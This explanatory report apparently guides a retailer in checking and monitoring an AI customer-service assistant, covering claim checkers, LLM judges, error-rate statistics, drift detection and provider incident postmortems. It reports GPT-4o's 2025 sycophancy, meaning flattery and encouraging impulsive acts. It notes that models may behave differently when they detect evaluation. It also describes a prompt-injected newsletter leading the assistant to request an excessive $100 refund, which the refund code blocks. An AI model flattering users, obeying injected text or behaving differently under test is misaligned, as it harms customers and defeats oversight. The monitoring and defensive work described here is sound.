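The table gives results from 2025 and 2026. Seo and colleagues tested general-purpose models and MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, on ClearFacts, a corrected set of claims. RAGTruth contains model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported words. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a small detector on RAGTruth and other material, including answers about software code. F1 combines precision and detection rate in one score, with a maximum of 100. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

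| Dataset | Checker | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearFacts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Macro F1 | 86.0 |
| ClearFacts | o1 | Macro F1 | 85.4 |
| ClearFacts | MiniCheck 7B | Macro F1 | 81.2 |
| RAGTruth, whole answers | Kovács and colleagues' 2B detector | F1 | 81.8 |
| RAGTruth, whole answers | Mulakkayala and colleagues' 13B detector | F1, mean of four usable runs | 78.8 |
| RAGTruth, single claims | Qwen 2.5 32B | Precision; detection rate | 40%; 86% |
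| Code answers | Kovács and colleagues' 2B detector | F1 on marked words | 60 |
| Code answers | Best untrained model judge | F1 on marked words | 22 |

Newer general-purpose models would probably score higher on ClearFacts. Score differences of a few points mean little, because the benchmarks contain errors. Seo and colleagues found that 117 of their 1,749 examples had the wrong label and another 159 were ambiguous. After they dealt with both, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine checkers they ranked.

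The result for single claims matters most to the retailer. Mulakkayala and colleagues' checker flagged 27% of supported claims. At that rate, a reply with three supported claims has a 61% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary replies, because the tested claims came from answers that another detector had already marked as suspect. But false flags will still be common, so what the software does with a flagged claim matters a great deal.

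Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three repairs on 916 flagged answers: deleting the claim, replacing it with text from the source, and rewriting it. Deletion removed the most unsupported content but kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that had nothing wrong with them. Replacement sometimes inserted text on a different topic, such as a sentence about a restaurant's menu in place of a claim about its atmosphere.

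Deletion would remove the one thing Helen asked about, so the software should quote the 30-day sentence from the returns page. Nandi and colleagues tested a similar fallback on 30 cases. Their checks blocked 16 of 29 correct first drafts. When the assistant quoted the policy after a failed repair, refusals fell from 13 to 4, and neither of two labellers found a wrong answer among the released answers. Nandi and colleagues did not test an assistant that always answers from the record or the policy text, which might work just as well for a question as simple as Helen's.

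### Citation checks and the Deloitte report

If the assistant cites a source, ordinary code can confirm that the page exists, that the software retrieved it for this request, and that any quoted words appear in it. These checks don't show whether the source supports the claim, since the assistant could cite the correct returns page and still misstate the return period as "60 days".

*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes citation errors in a report that Deloitte's Australian firm delivered in 2025. The government had commissioned the report to find out whether a system behind its welfare rules was working as intended. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. It also credited a law professor with a book that doesn't exist. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the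 problem because the book was outside the professor's field and Rudge had never heard of it.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released its correspondence with Deloitte. The firm had acknowledged using generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and confirmed that the tools probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. Deloitte corrected the report and said its findings and recommendations still stood. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that the firm had refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

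A library search would have exposed the invented books. According to a journalist's enquiry in the released documents, the report also gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and cited it in support of modular system design, although the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Detecting that mismatch requires a person or tool to compare the article's text with the claim, which a library search does not do.

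### Agreement between repeated answers

Another check needs no document. The software sends the assistant the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. A common measure is semantic entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, where P is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers give Helen 30 days and three give her 60, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero.

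High entropy is a good reason to distrust an answer, but low entropy is only weak evidence that the answer is right. If the model relied on an outdated page that says 60 days, it would give the same wrong answer all ten times. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested agreement on a related task. A model repeatedly translated security rules into logic, and the software kept the most common translation. Experts judged that translation unsafe in 5 of 20 cases.

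### A second language model as judge

A judge is a language model that grades a reply against written criteria, often called a rubric. It can apply criteria that are hard to express in code. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives its judge eight rules for an online retailer's refund agent. Among other things, the agent must read the policy for the item ordered, refund exactly the authorised amount and tell the customer only what its lookups support. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

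The verdict can vary with the model used as a judge. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three judge models from different families grade the same rewritten answers. One flagged unsupported content in 65% of them and another in 98%. All three ranked the repair methods in the same order, so judge models may be more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant than for measuring how often either is wrong.

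A judge's reports also depend on the categories in its rubric. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, its automated gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In another batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. The judge had detected many such defects, but its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a later set of 220 conversations, 113 of the judge's 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart were under "brand voice". The gate also did not use the judge's scores, because the developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed tests.

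*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) reports that large reasoning models change a substantial share of their verdicts when asked again. As a remedy, it proposes breaking a policy into narrow questions for small models and leaving counting, dates and the final decision to code. For example, the retailer could ask a model only whether the reply states a return period, then use code to extract the number and compare it with 30.

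### Formal rules for narrow policies

If a policy is short and exact, software can go further and prove that a reply contradicts it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a commercial version. A model extracts variables and logical rules from a policy document, and staff review and test them. For the retailer, one rule might be:

return_allowed → days_since_delivery ≤ 30

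When the assistant writes a reply, a model translates it into the same variables. "You have 60 days" implies that Helen may return the toaster on day 60. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then finds the contradiction.

The proof covers only what the policy's variables capture. If no variable records whether an item is unused, "You can return the toaster after using it for a week" could pass as valid. The AWS service works only in English and on complete replies. It reports its findings but doesn't block replies, so the retailer's own code has to do that.

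Translation into logic is the weakest step. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) tested it on FOLIO, a benchmark of logic problems in plain English, in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, a paper partly from AWS. Their best model was right 44% of the time on the first attempt, and the median translation took about four seconds. Returns policies use a narrower vocabulary, so results there could be much better. To check a single deadline, the retailer can skip translation and use pattern matching to extract the number of days.

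Some policies are ambiguous. *DRIP-R* (2026) collects examples from Amazon's returns policy, including a late fee that depends on what counts as meeting the "return by date". Acar and Goldweber handle such ambiguity by enforcing a reading strict enough to be safe whichever meaning the policy's author intended. Suppose the retailer's page says "30 days" without saying whether the period starts at dispatch or at delivery. For a toaster dispatched on 1 June and delivered on 4 June, the assistant can safely promise a refund until 1 July. If Helen asks on 3 July, the question should go to staff.

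### Human review, and documents that are wrong

All these automated checks assume the returns page is correct. If the retailer cut its return period from 60 days to 30 last month and nobody updated the page, Helen's reply is wrong even though the page fully supports it. Storing the period once, in a field that supplies both the help page and the refund code, prevents this particular error. The retailer also has to remove old pages from the search index.

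The evidence must also come from trusted sources. The newsletter in Helen's first email contained a request for a $100 refund, so a checker that received the whole context could mistake that request for evidence that the refund was justified. The software should use the source labels it already keeps to give the checker only the help pages and order records.

A member of staff can check whether the source page is correct, decide what an ambiguous clause means and notice what a reply left out. But people also disagree. Two annotators each examined 344 difficult examples for Seo and colleagues, taking about four minutes per example, and at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' batches, a second, deliberately sceptical check confirmed 85 of the 147 suspected problems that reviewers had raised.

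Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of fact-checking methods, that professional fact-checkers also compare claims with accepted sources rather than directly with the world. The fact-checkers' verdicts are easier to challenge than a bare label because readers can see which source each verdict is based on. The retailer's reviewers should likewise record the page and version they relied on, so that staff can find the affected replies if the page turns out to be wrong.

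### Which checks run on every reply

Fixed comparisons are cheap enough for every reply. Repeating ten answers for each of the retailer's 100,000 daily requests would take a million extra model runs, and reviewing every reply by hand would take more than 6,600 hours a day. A sensible division is:

| Check | What a pass establishes | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and amounts against stored fields | The figure matches the policy or order record | Every reply |
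| Citation check | The page exists and contains the quoted words | Every reply |
| Entailment model | A passage probably supports each claim | Every reply that makes a factual claim |
| Formal rules | The reply fits the rules as encoded | Every reply about eligibility |
| Repeated answers | The assistant answers consistently | A sample of common questions |
| Model judge | The reply probably meets the rubric | A random sample |
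| Human review | The reply, and the page behind it, seem right to a trained person | A smaller random sample, plus disputes |

The samples should come from replies as customers received them, after any repairs. They must also include replies that no check flagged, because reviewing only flagged replies would never reveal what the checks miss. Reviewing 200 replies at four minutes each takes about 13 hours.

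### Correcting the error rate for an imperfect judge

If the judge flags 6% of a random sample, that is not the assistant's error rate, because some flagged replies are correct and some passed replies are wrong. To estimate the true rate, the retailer needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which it gets by comparing the judge's verdicts with staff verdicts on the same replies. Sensitivity, which this report has called the detection rate, is the share of wrong replies that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of correct replies that it passes, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

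The flagged replies consist of wrong replies that the judge caught and correct ones that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.97, the estimate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. In a sample of 1,000 replies, about 39 would be wrong. The judge would catch 31 of them, miss 8 and flag 29 correct replies, for 60 flags in all. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to the share of correct answers, so its "sensitivity" is what this section calls specificity. Its analysis also shows that, with this judge, the raw figure is too high when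 the true error rate is below about 13% and too low above that.

The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the real specificity were 0.95, the same 6% would imply a true rate of 1.3%. Suppose the retailer's judge graded 2,000 replies, and staff measured its accuracy on 300 correct replies and 100 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 6.5%. Labelling 1,500 correct replies would narrow the interval to between 2.2% and 5.8% but take about 80 more hours of work.

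Wrong replies are harder to collect, because at a 3.9% error rate staff would have to read about 2,600 random replies to find 100 wrong ones. They could instead plant errors in correct replies, as Kovács and colleagues did to build their benchmark. But planted errors may be easier for the judge to spot than real ones. If so, staff would overestimate the judge's sensitivity, and the corrected error rate would be too low.

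Researchers already use the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether two remarks by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the study used these figures to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that the model is equally accurate across the whole set.

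*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula also requires a judge that does better than chance. If the judge doesn't flag wrong replies more often than correct ones, the denominator is zero or negative. The gate in Zhang and colleagues' 100 conversations fails this test because it flagged nothing. Its measured sensitivity was 0 and its specificity 1, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Only human review could show how many of those conversations had gone wrong.

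Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator, known as Youden's J, because a small J magnifies every error in the other figures. J can also change with the model that writes the answers. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Fiedler found that reusing one model's calibration for another could make the worse model look better, with apparent confidence. If the retailer's provider updates its model, staff therefore need to label a set of the updated model's replies before comparing its error rate with the old model's.

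## Tracking how a deployed model's behaviour changes

Labelling fresh replies after a model update only helps if the retailer knows the model has changed, and providers don't always announce changes. Behaviour tracking therefore runs on a schedule and compares each result with earlier ones.

### Three sources of measurement

A fixed test set is a collection of requests with known correct answers that the software sends to the assistant at regular intervals. The retailer might write 1,000 such requests, including Helen's question about her toaster, and run them every night on a copy of the assistant whose refund tool pays out no money. Because the requests stay the same, a change in the results cannot be due to customers asking different questions.

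The set covers only situations that the people who wrote it thought of, and it goes out of date. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 45, the expected answers have to change on the same day. Developers who read the failures every morning will tend to adjust the prompt to suit those questions, so it is sensible to keep part of the set hidden from them.

A scored sample of real traffic covers the questions customers ask. The software draws replies at random each day, and staff or a judge model grade them, with a correction for the judge's errors. But the questions change as well as the assistant, so a worse score could be due to either.

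Operational signals are counts the software can produce without grading anything, such as refusals, tool calls, tokens used, refunds, handovers to staff and complaints. They cover all 100,000 daily requests and are available within minutes, but they are only indirect evidence of answer quality. If a model update makes the assistant look up every order twice, the kettle request takes four passes through the model instead of three and costs more, though Helen receives the same correct reply. Fewer complaints could mean that answers have improved or that the assistant has started approving refunds it should refuse.

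### Baselines and alarm thresholds

A baseline records what the measurements look like when nothing is wrong. The retailer can run the fixed test set twenty times over two weeks in which nobody changes the application. The results will still vary a little, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. If the pass rate averages 96% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, an alarm set three standard deviations below the average goes off when the rate falls to 94.8%.

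Operational signals also vary with the calendar, so the retailer should compare a Monday in January with other Mondays in January. If complaints average 50 a day and arrive independently, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 7, and an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at more than 71 complaints. Real complaints vary more, because one bad batch of kettles can produce dozens.

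A moving baseline can hide a slow change. Suppose the assistant's error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, from 4% to 6% over ten weeks. Software that compares each week only with the one before will probably never raise an alarm, but comparing each week with a baseline fixed at the last sign-off would reveal the rise. The retailer can use both, because a moving baseline is better for detecting sudden changes when the numbers vary with the season.

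Frequent testing produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate raises 2.6 false alarms a year on average, and twenty such tests together raise about one a week. With a fixed test set, the easiest remedy is to rerun the test straight away and alert staff only if both runs fail. If the two runs are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, but an 80% chance of catching a real change also falls to 64%.

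### Comparing two error rates

Suppose staff graded 2,000 random replies last month and found 80 wrong (4%), then graded 2,000 this month and found 112 wrong (5.6%). To judge whether chance could explain the rise, they can divide the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes, and p is the combined error rate, 4.8%. The resulting z is 2.37. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time, so the rise is probably real. With only 200 replies a month, even a rise from 8 errors to 12 gives a z of 0.92, which could easily be due to chance.

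The retailer should decide in advance how large a rise it needs to detect. To detect a rise from 4% to 6% with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real) at the 5% level (a 5% chance of an alarm if nothing has changed), the number of replies in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a smaller rise requires far more replies, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

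| Rise in error rate | Replies needed in each period | Staff time at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 5% | 6,700 | 450 hours |
| 4% to 6% | 1,860 | 124 hours |
| 4% to 8% | 550 | 37 hours |
| 4% to 10% | 280 | 19 hours |

A judge model is cheaper, but its mistakes make the difference harder to detect. With the judge from the previous section, which catches 80% of wrong replies and flags 3% of correct ones, detecting the rise from 4% to 6% would take about 4,200 replies in each period. The formula also assumes independent replies, so asking 186 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 1,860 different ones.

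A fixed test set can give stronger evidence of a change because each question's results can be compared before and after an update. Suppose the assistant fails 40 of 1,000 questions before an update and 55 after it. Treated as two separate samples, these results give a z of only 1.58. Suppose the update fixed 10 of the old failures but caused 25 failures on questions that used to pass. McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed, gives (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10), or 2.54, which is much stronger evidence. Staff can also examine the 25 new failures to investigate what went wrong.

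### Comparing distributions and text

Some measurements have several categories instead of a right and a wrong. The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, compares the share of cases in each category with the baseline share:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. However, the PSI can stay below 0.1 even when a rare action becomes much more common. Suppose the assistant normally answers a question in 75% of requests, looks up an order in 20%, pays a refund in 2% and hands over to staff in 3%. This week refunds have doubled to 4% and answers have fallen to 73%. The PSI is only 0.014, although the retailer is paying out an extra $60,000 a day. A comparison of two proportions on refunds alone would give a z of about 26.

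With small samples, the population stability index (PSI) overstates change. With ten categories and 100 cases in each period, the average PSI is roughly 0.18 even if nothing has changed. The index suits a broad summary of large samples, but any category that involves moving money needs its own alarm.

Comparing free text requires a measure of similarity. One common method, maximum mean discrepancy, takes two sets of replies to the same prompt and calculates:

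MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose the assistant answers a question about the returns period with "30" or "60", and the similarity of two answers is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If it used to answer "30" 90% of the time and now does so 70% of the time, the result is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. To test whether chance could produce 0.08, the software pools the old and new answers, splits them at random a thousand times and counts how often the result is at least 0.08.

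For whole sentences, the software can compare characters or embeddings. The choice affects which changes the test can detect, since "You have 30 days" and "You have 60 days" have very similar embeddings. The test also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so it would give a clear alarm if the assistant started greeting customers by name.

### Changes in users and changes in the model

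An error rate can rise because the mix of requests changes, without any change in the assistant. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of general questions and 12% of refund disputes wrong. In December, disputes make up 20% of requests, so the overall error rate is 4%. In January, customers return unwanted presents, disputes rise to 40% of requests, and the error rate rises to 6%. To check whether the assistant also got worse, the retailer can apply January's error rate for each type of request to December's mix. The result is still 4%, so the change in mix accounts for the whole rise. Customers do receive more wrong replies, but going back to an older model would not reduce them.

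This works only if staff have divided the requests into the right groups. A more general method is to replay January's emails through December's version of the assistant, provided the older model is still available and the retailer is allowed to keep the emails. If the old version also gets 6% wrong, the customers have changed. The two causes can also affect each other, because an assistant that becomes more generous will attract more refund requests.

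Software can also monitor the questions directly. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor in which a language model scores how relevant each prompt is to the application's purpose. The monitor keeps a rolling average of the scores and raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold that the user sets. On synthetic prompts about software development, the relevance scores were 86% accurate. When asked directly, with no examples or scoring guide, a model called every prompt relevant. A monitor like this could reveal that people had started using the retailer's assistant for their homework. It would probably miss the January shift, because refund disputes are within the assistant's purpose.

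To find out which part of the assistant has changed, the retailer can send some fixed questions straight to the provider's model, with a fixed prompt and no retrieved documents, and others through the whole application. If only the answers from the whole application change, the cause is probably in the retailer's own prompt, help pages or code.

### Detecting unannounced model changes

Interest in this problem grew after *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the 2023 paper's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Much of that fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A person could easily delete the marks, but a program that ran the output unedited would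 break, so deployers have to watch for this kind of change.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used maximum mean discrepancy to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama models were serving the same models that Meta had released. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave a different distribution of replies from Meta's originals. A host can cause this without intending to deceive, for example by storing the model's weights at lower precision to save memory.

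*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token, because testing long replies every hour would be expensive. It records the log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its candidate tokens. Small shifts show up in these numbers long before the chosen word changes. The researchers queried 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Their software compared each 24-query window with the one before it and reported a change when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum.

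A threshold of twelve standard deviations is far stricter than the usual three, but with 189 tests run every hour, or 4,536 a day, a threshold of three would raise about six false alarms daily if the differences followed a normal curve. With the threshold of twelve, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. The changes remain unconfirmed because the two providers whose replies the paper reports, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not share details. Nebius did say it makes changes regularly. A shift in log-probabilities may also have no effect on the text a customer reads.

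Many services don't supply log-probabilities, so the deployer has to detect changes from the output text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a hypothesis test, with "the model has not changed" as the default, and looks for queries that use the fewest tokens while keeping both false alarms and missed changes low. The changes it considers include further training, compression and an edited system prompt.

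The number of queries needed to detect a change in the model depends heavily on the prompt. If a model is split evenly between two answers, a shift of 0.2 in the log-odds moves the first answer from 50% to 55%. The same shift moves an answer from 99% only to 99.2%, which would take far more queries to detect. The retailer can use evenly split prompts to detect changes, but these prompts don't measure quality, so an alarm should trigger a run of the full test set.

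A deployer that buys access through a reseller also has to find out whether it is getting the model it pays for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for this.

### Gates for model updates

When a provider offers dated versions of a model, the retailer can test a new one before adopting it. Chishti and colleagues propose a three-part procedure for this. A production contract states what the application must do, with measurable limits. A test suite groups prompts by the risk they represent and runs each prompt several times. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the limit for that group and sends the update for review if any group fails. The table lists the limits from their example, a coding assistant, and equivalents for the retailer.

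| Coding assistant | Limit | Retailer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Database code passes its tests | More than 95%, plus some mandatory tests | Answers about returns match the policy |
| JSON output is valid | 100% | Refund calls match the schema |
| Code passes security tests | No violations | No refund exceeds the price paid |

Separate limits matter because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the retailer tests 900 policy questions and 100 refund calls. An update raises correct policy answers from 94% to 96% but cuts valid refund calls from 100% to 90%. The overall pass rate rises from 94.6% to 95.4%, even though one refund call in ten now fails.

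Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable between models, while structured output changed more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra fields, either of which would break software that expected the old form. They also found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign of a silent change, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness is at least as likely.

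They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition. With 200 tests, a model that truly passes 96% of the time would fail a "more than 95%" gate in over a quarter of attempts. A model that makes 50 valid refund calls out of 50 meets the 100% limit, but that result is also consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. A contract should therefore state the number of tests along with the limit.

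A gate can't stop a change that the provider makes without a new version name. The retailer discovers such a change through its scheduled tests, after customers have already received the altered replies. Chishti and colleagues suggest adapting the prompt, revising the workflow or switching to a fallback, then testing again. The retailer's fallback could be a second provider's model that has already passed the gate, with staff approving refunds in the meantime.

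### What providers' own monitoring missed

Providers have far more data than the retailer and still miss changes in their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

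OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in the company's fixed evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results.

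OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and could see the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy, committed to letting behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics are good, and promised to announce even subtle updates. The retailer could easily make the same mistake, because customers would give high ratings to an assistant that approved every refund.

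Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that run Claude. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On 25 August a faulty setting began inserting stray characters, such as Thai words in English replies. At about the same time, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

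Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks and trial releases to small groups, missed these faults for several reasons, according to the company. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the faults barely showed up in the evaluations. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

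Sample size was probably part of the problem. If misrouted requests had a 20% error rate instead of 4%, then with 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise by only 0.13 points. Detecting that rise would take about 370,000 graded replies in each period, compared with about 1,200 if 16% of requests were affected. More specific signals would have revealed the fault sooner. Thai text in a reply to an English question is so rare that a handful of cases is good evidence of a fault. Misrouted customers also tended to stay on the wrong servers, so the errors would have been easier to notice when grouped by customer than in the overall average.

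Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, though the fix took longer to reach every platform. It also reversed the other two changes, replaced the approximate calculation behind the compiler bug with an exact one, and added tests for unexpected characters. It said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

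A similar report from April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes in the software around the model. The first reduced how long the model reasoned by default. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The third added an instruction to the system prompt to keep replies short. Weeks of testing found no harm from this instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

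Deployers make these kinds of changes themselves. Anthropic's API, the service that other companies build on, was unaffected, so fixed questions sent straight to the model would not have revealed the problems. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that always starts a new conversation would never trigger it. The retailer's test set should include a customer who returns to the same conversation the next day. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to this system prompt, tests the effect of individual lines, and releases risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that the public has, rather than the one it uses to test new features.

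*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on an investigation into user complaints that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had become worse. The team found no single large fault and attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller problems and shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

The dates in these reports give some idea of how often a deployer should test.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
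|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
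| Request for short replies in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

With monthly tests, five of the seven could have started and ended between two runs. Running a short test set every night and a full one every week would have meant testing during nearly all of them, but the tests would have caught only those that affected the questions in the set. Anthropic says user reports helped it find the causes in both of its investigations, so the retailer should also make it easy for customers to flag a bad reply and for staff to link the complaint to the request.

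### NIST's review of monitoring practice

No accepted standard sets out how to do this monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, collects the problems that practitioners report. The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal agency staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. Those figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team applied the same themes to extracts from the papers.

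The result is a list of six categories of monitoring, each with its own gaps and barriers.

| Category | What it asks | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Setting baselines and thresholds, comparing models, detecting drift, finding reliable right answers, tracking over long periods |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many systems, costs beyond computing |
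| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of good quality? | Little knowledge of who users are, what they intend and how they and the system affect each other; unused usage data; the burden of collecting feedback |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service, complex and changing policies |
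| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit, incident records that miss widely spread harm, open-weight models that nobody can track |

The retailer's fixed test set and scored sample are mainly functionality monitoring, and its cost and delay figures are mainly operational monitoring. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the topic. One attendee warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. If the retailer's customers do the same, a rise in bad ratings is still informative, but the level of the ratings is a poor estimate of the error rate.

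Other problems affect every category. Practitioners lack trusted guidelines for methods and tools, and measures that suit one application may not suit another. Deployers can't see inside the models they rent, and companies have little incentive to share information about incidents. Monitoring can expose private data, costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. New models and features also arrive faster than people can review them. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test than with customers.

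The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't compare methods or measure how often monitoring fails. It also leaves basic questions unanswered, including who should monitor, how often, which measurements to automate, and how monitoring relates to an audit. Several workshop comments closely match the retailer's situation. Attendees asked whether anyone had established a baseline, called for thresholds that trigger a review, and said that it was often unclear what to do once an anomaly appeared. The retailer can decide this in advance by naming, for each alarm, the person who responds and the action they may take without further approval, such as suspending the refund tool.

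## Recording requests, outputs and control decisions

Whoever responds to an alarm has to work out what happened, often days later, when the prompt or the model may already have changed. They need a trace, the linked record of one request from the incoming message to the final action. A good trace shows someone who wasn't there what the assistant did, what information it had, and why each check passed or failed.

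### The trace of a blocked refund

Suppose the newsletter below Helen's message gets past the guard model, and the assistant requests a $100 refund for her $34 kettle. The refund code refuses. A shortened trace might look like this, with every entry carrying the same trace ID:

| Time | Step | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02.1 | Email arrives | Message 881; customer 2291, matched by verified signature |
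| 10:14:02.3 | Guard scores the email | Guard version 3.2; score 0.41; threshold 0.85; passed |
| 10:14:02.5 | Help-page search | Damaged-goods page, version 12; label "trusted" |
| 10:14:02.6 | First model call | Exact model version; prompt version 58; email labelled "untrusted"; output: order lookup |
| 10:14:04.0 | Order lookup | Order 48213; price $34; owner 2291; schema version 4; passed |
| 10:14:04.1 | Second model call | Same model and prompt; output: refund of $100 |
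| 10:14:05.5 | Refund check | Rule version 9; $100 requested, $34 allowed; refused |
| 10:14:05.6 | Final action | No payment; case sent to staff |

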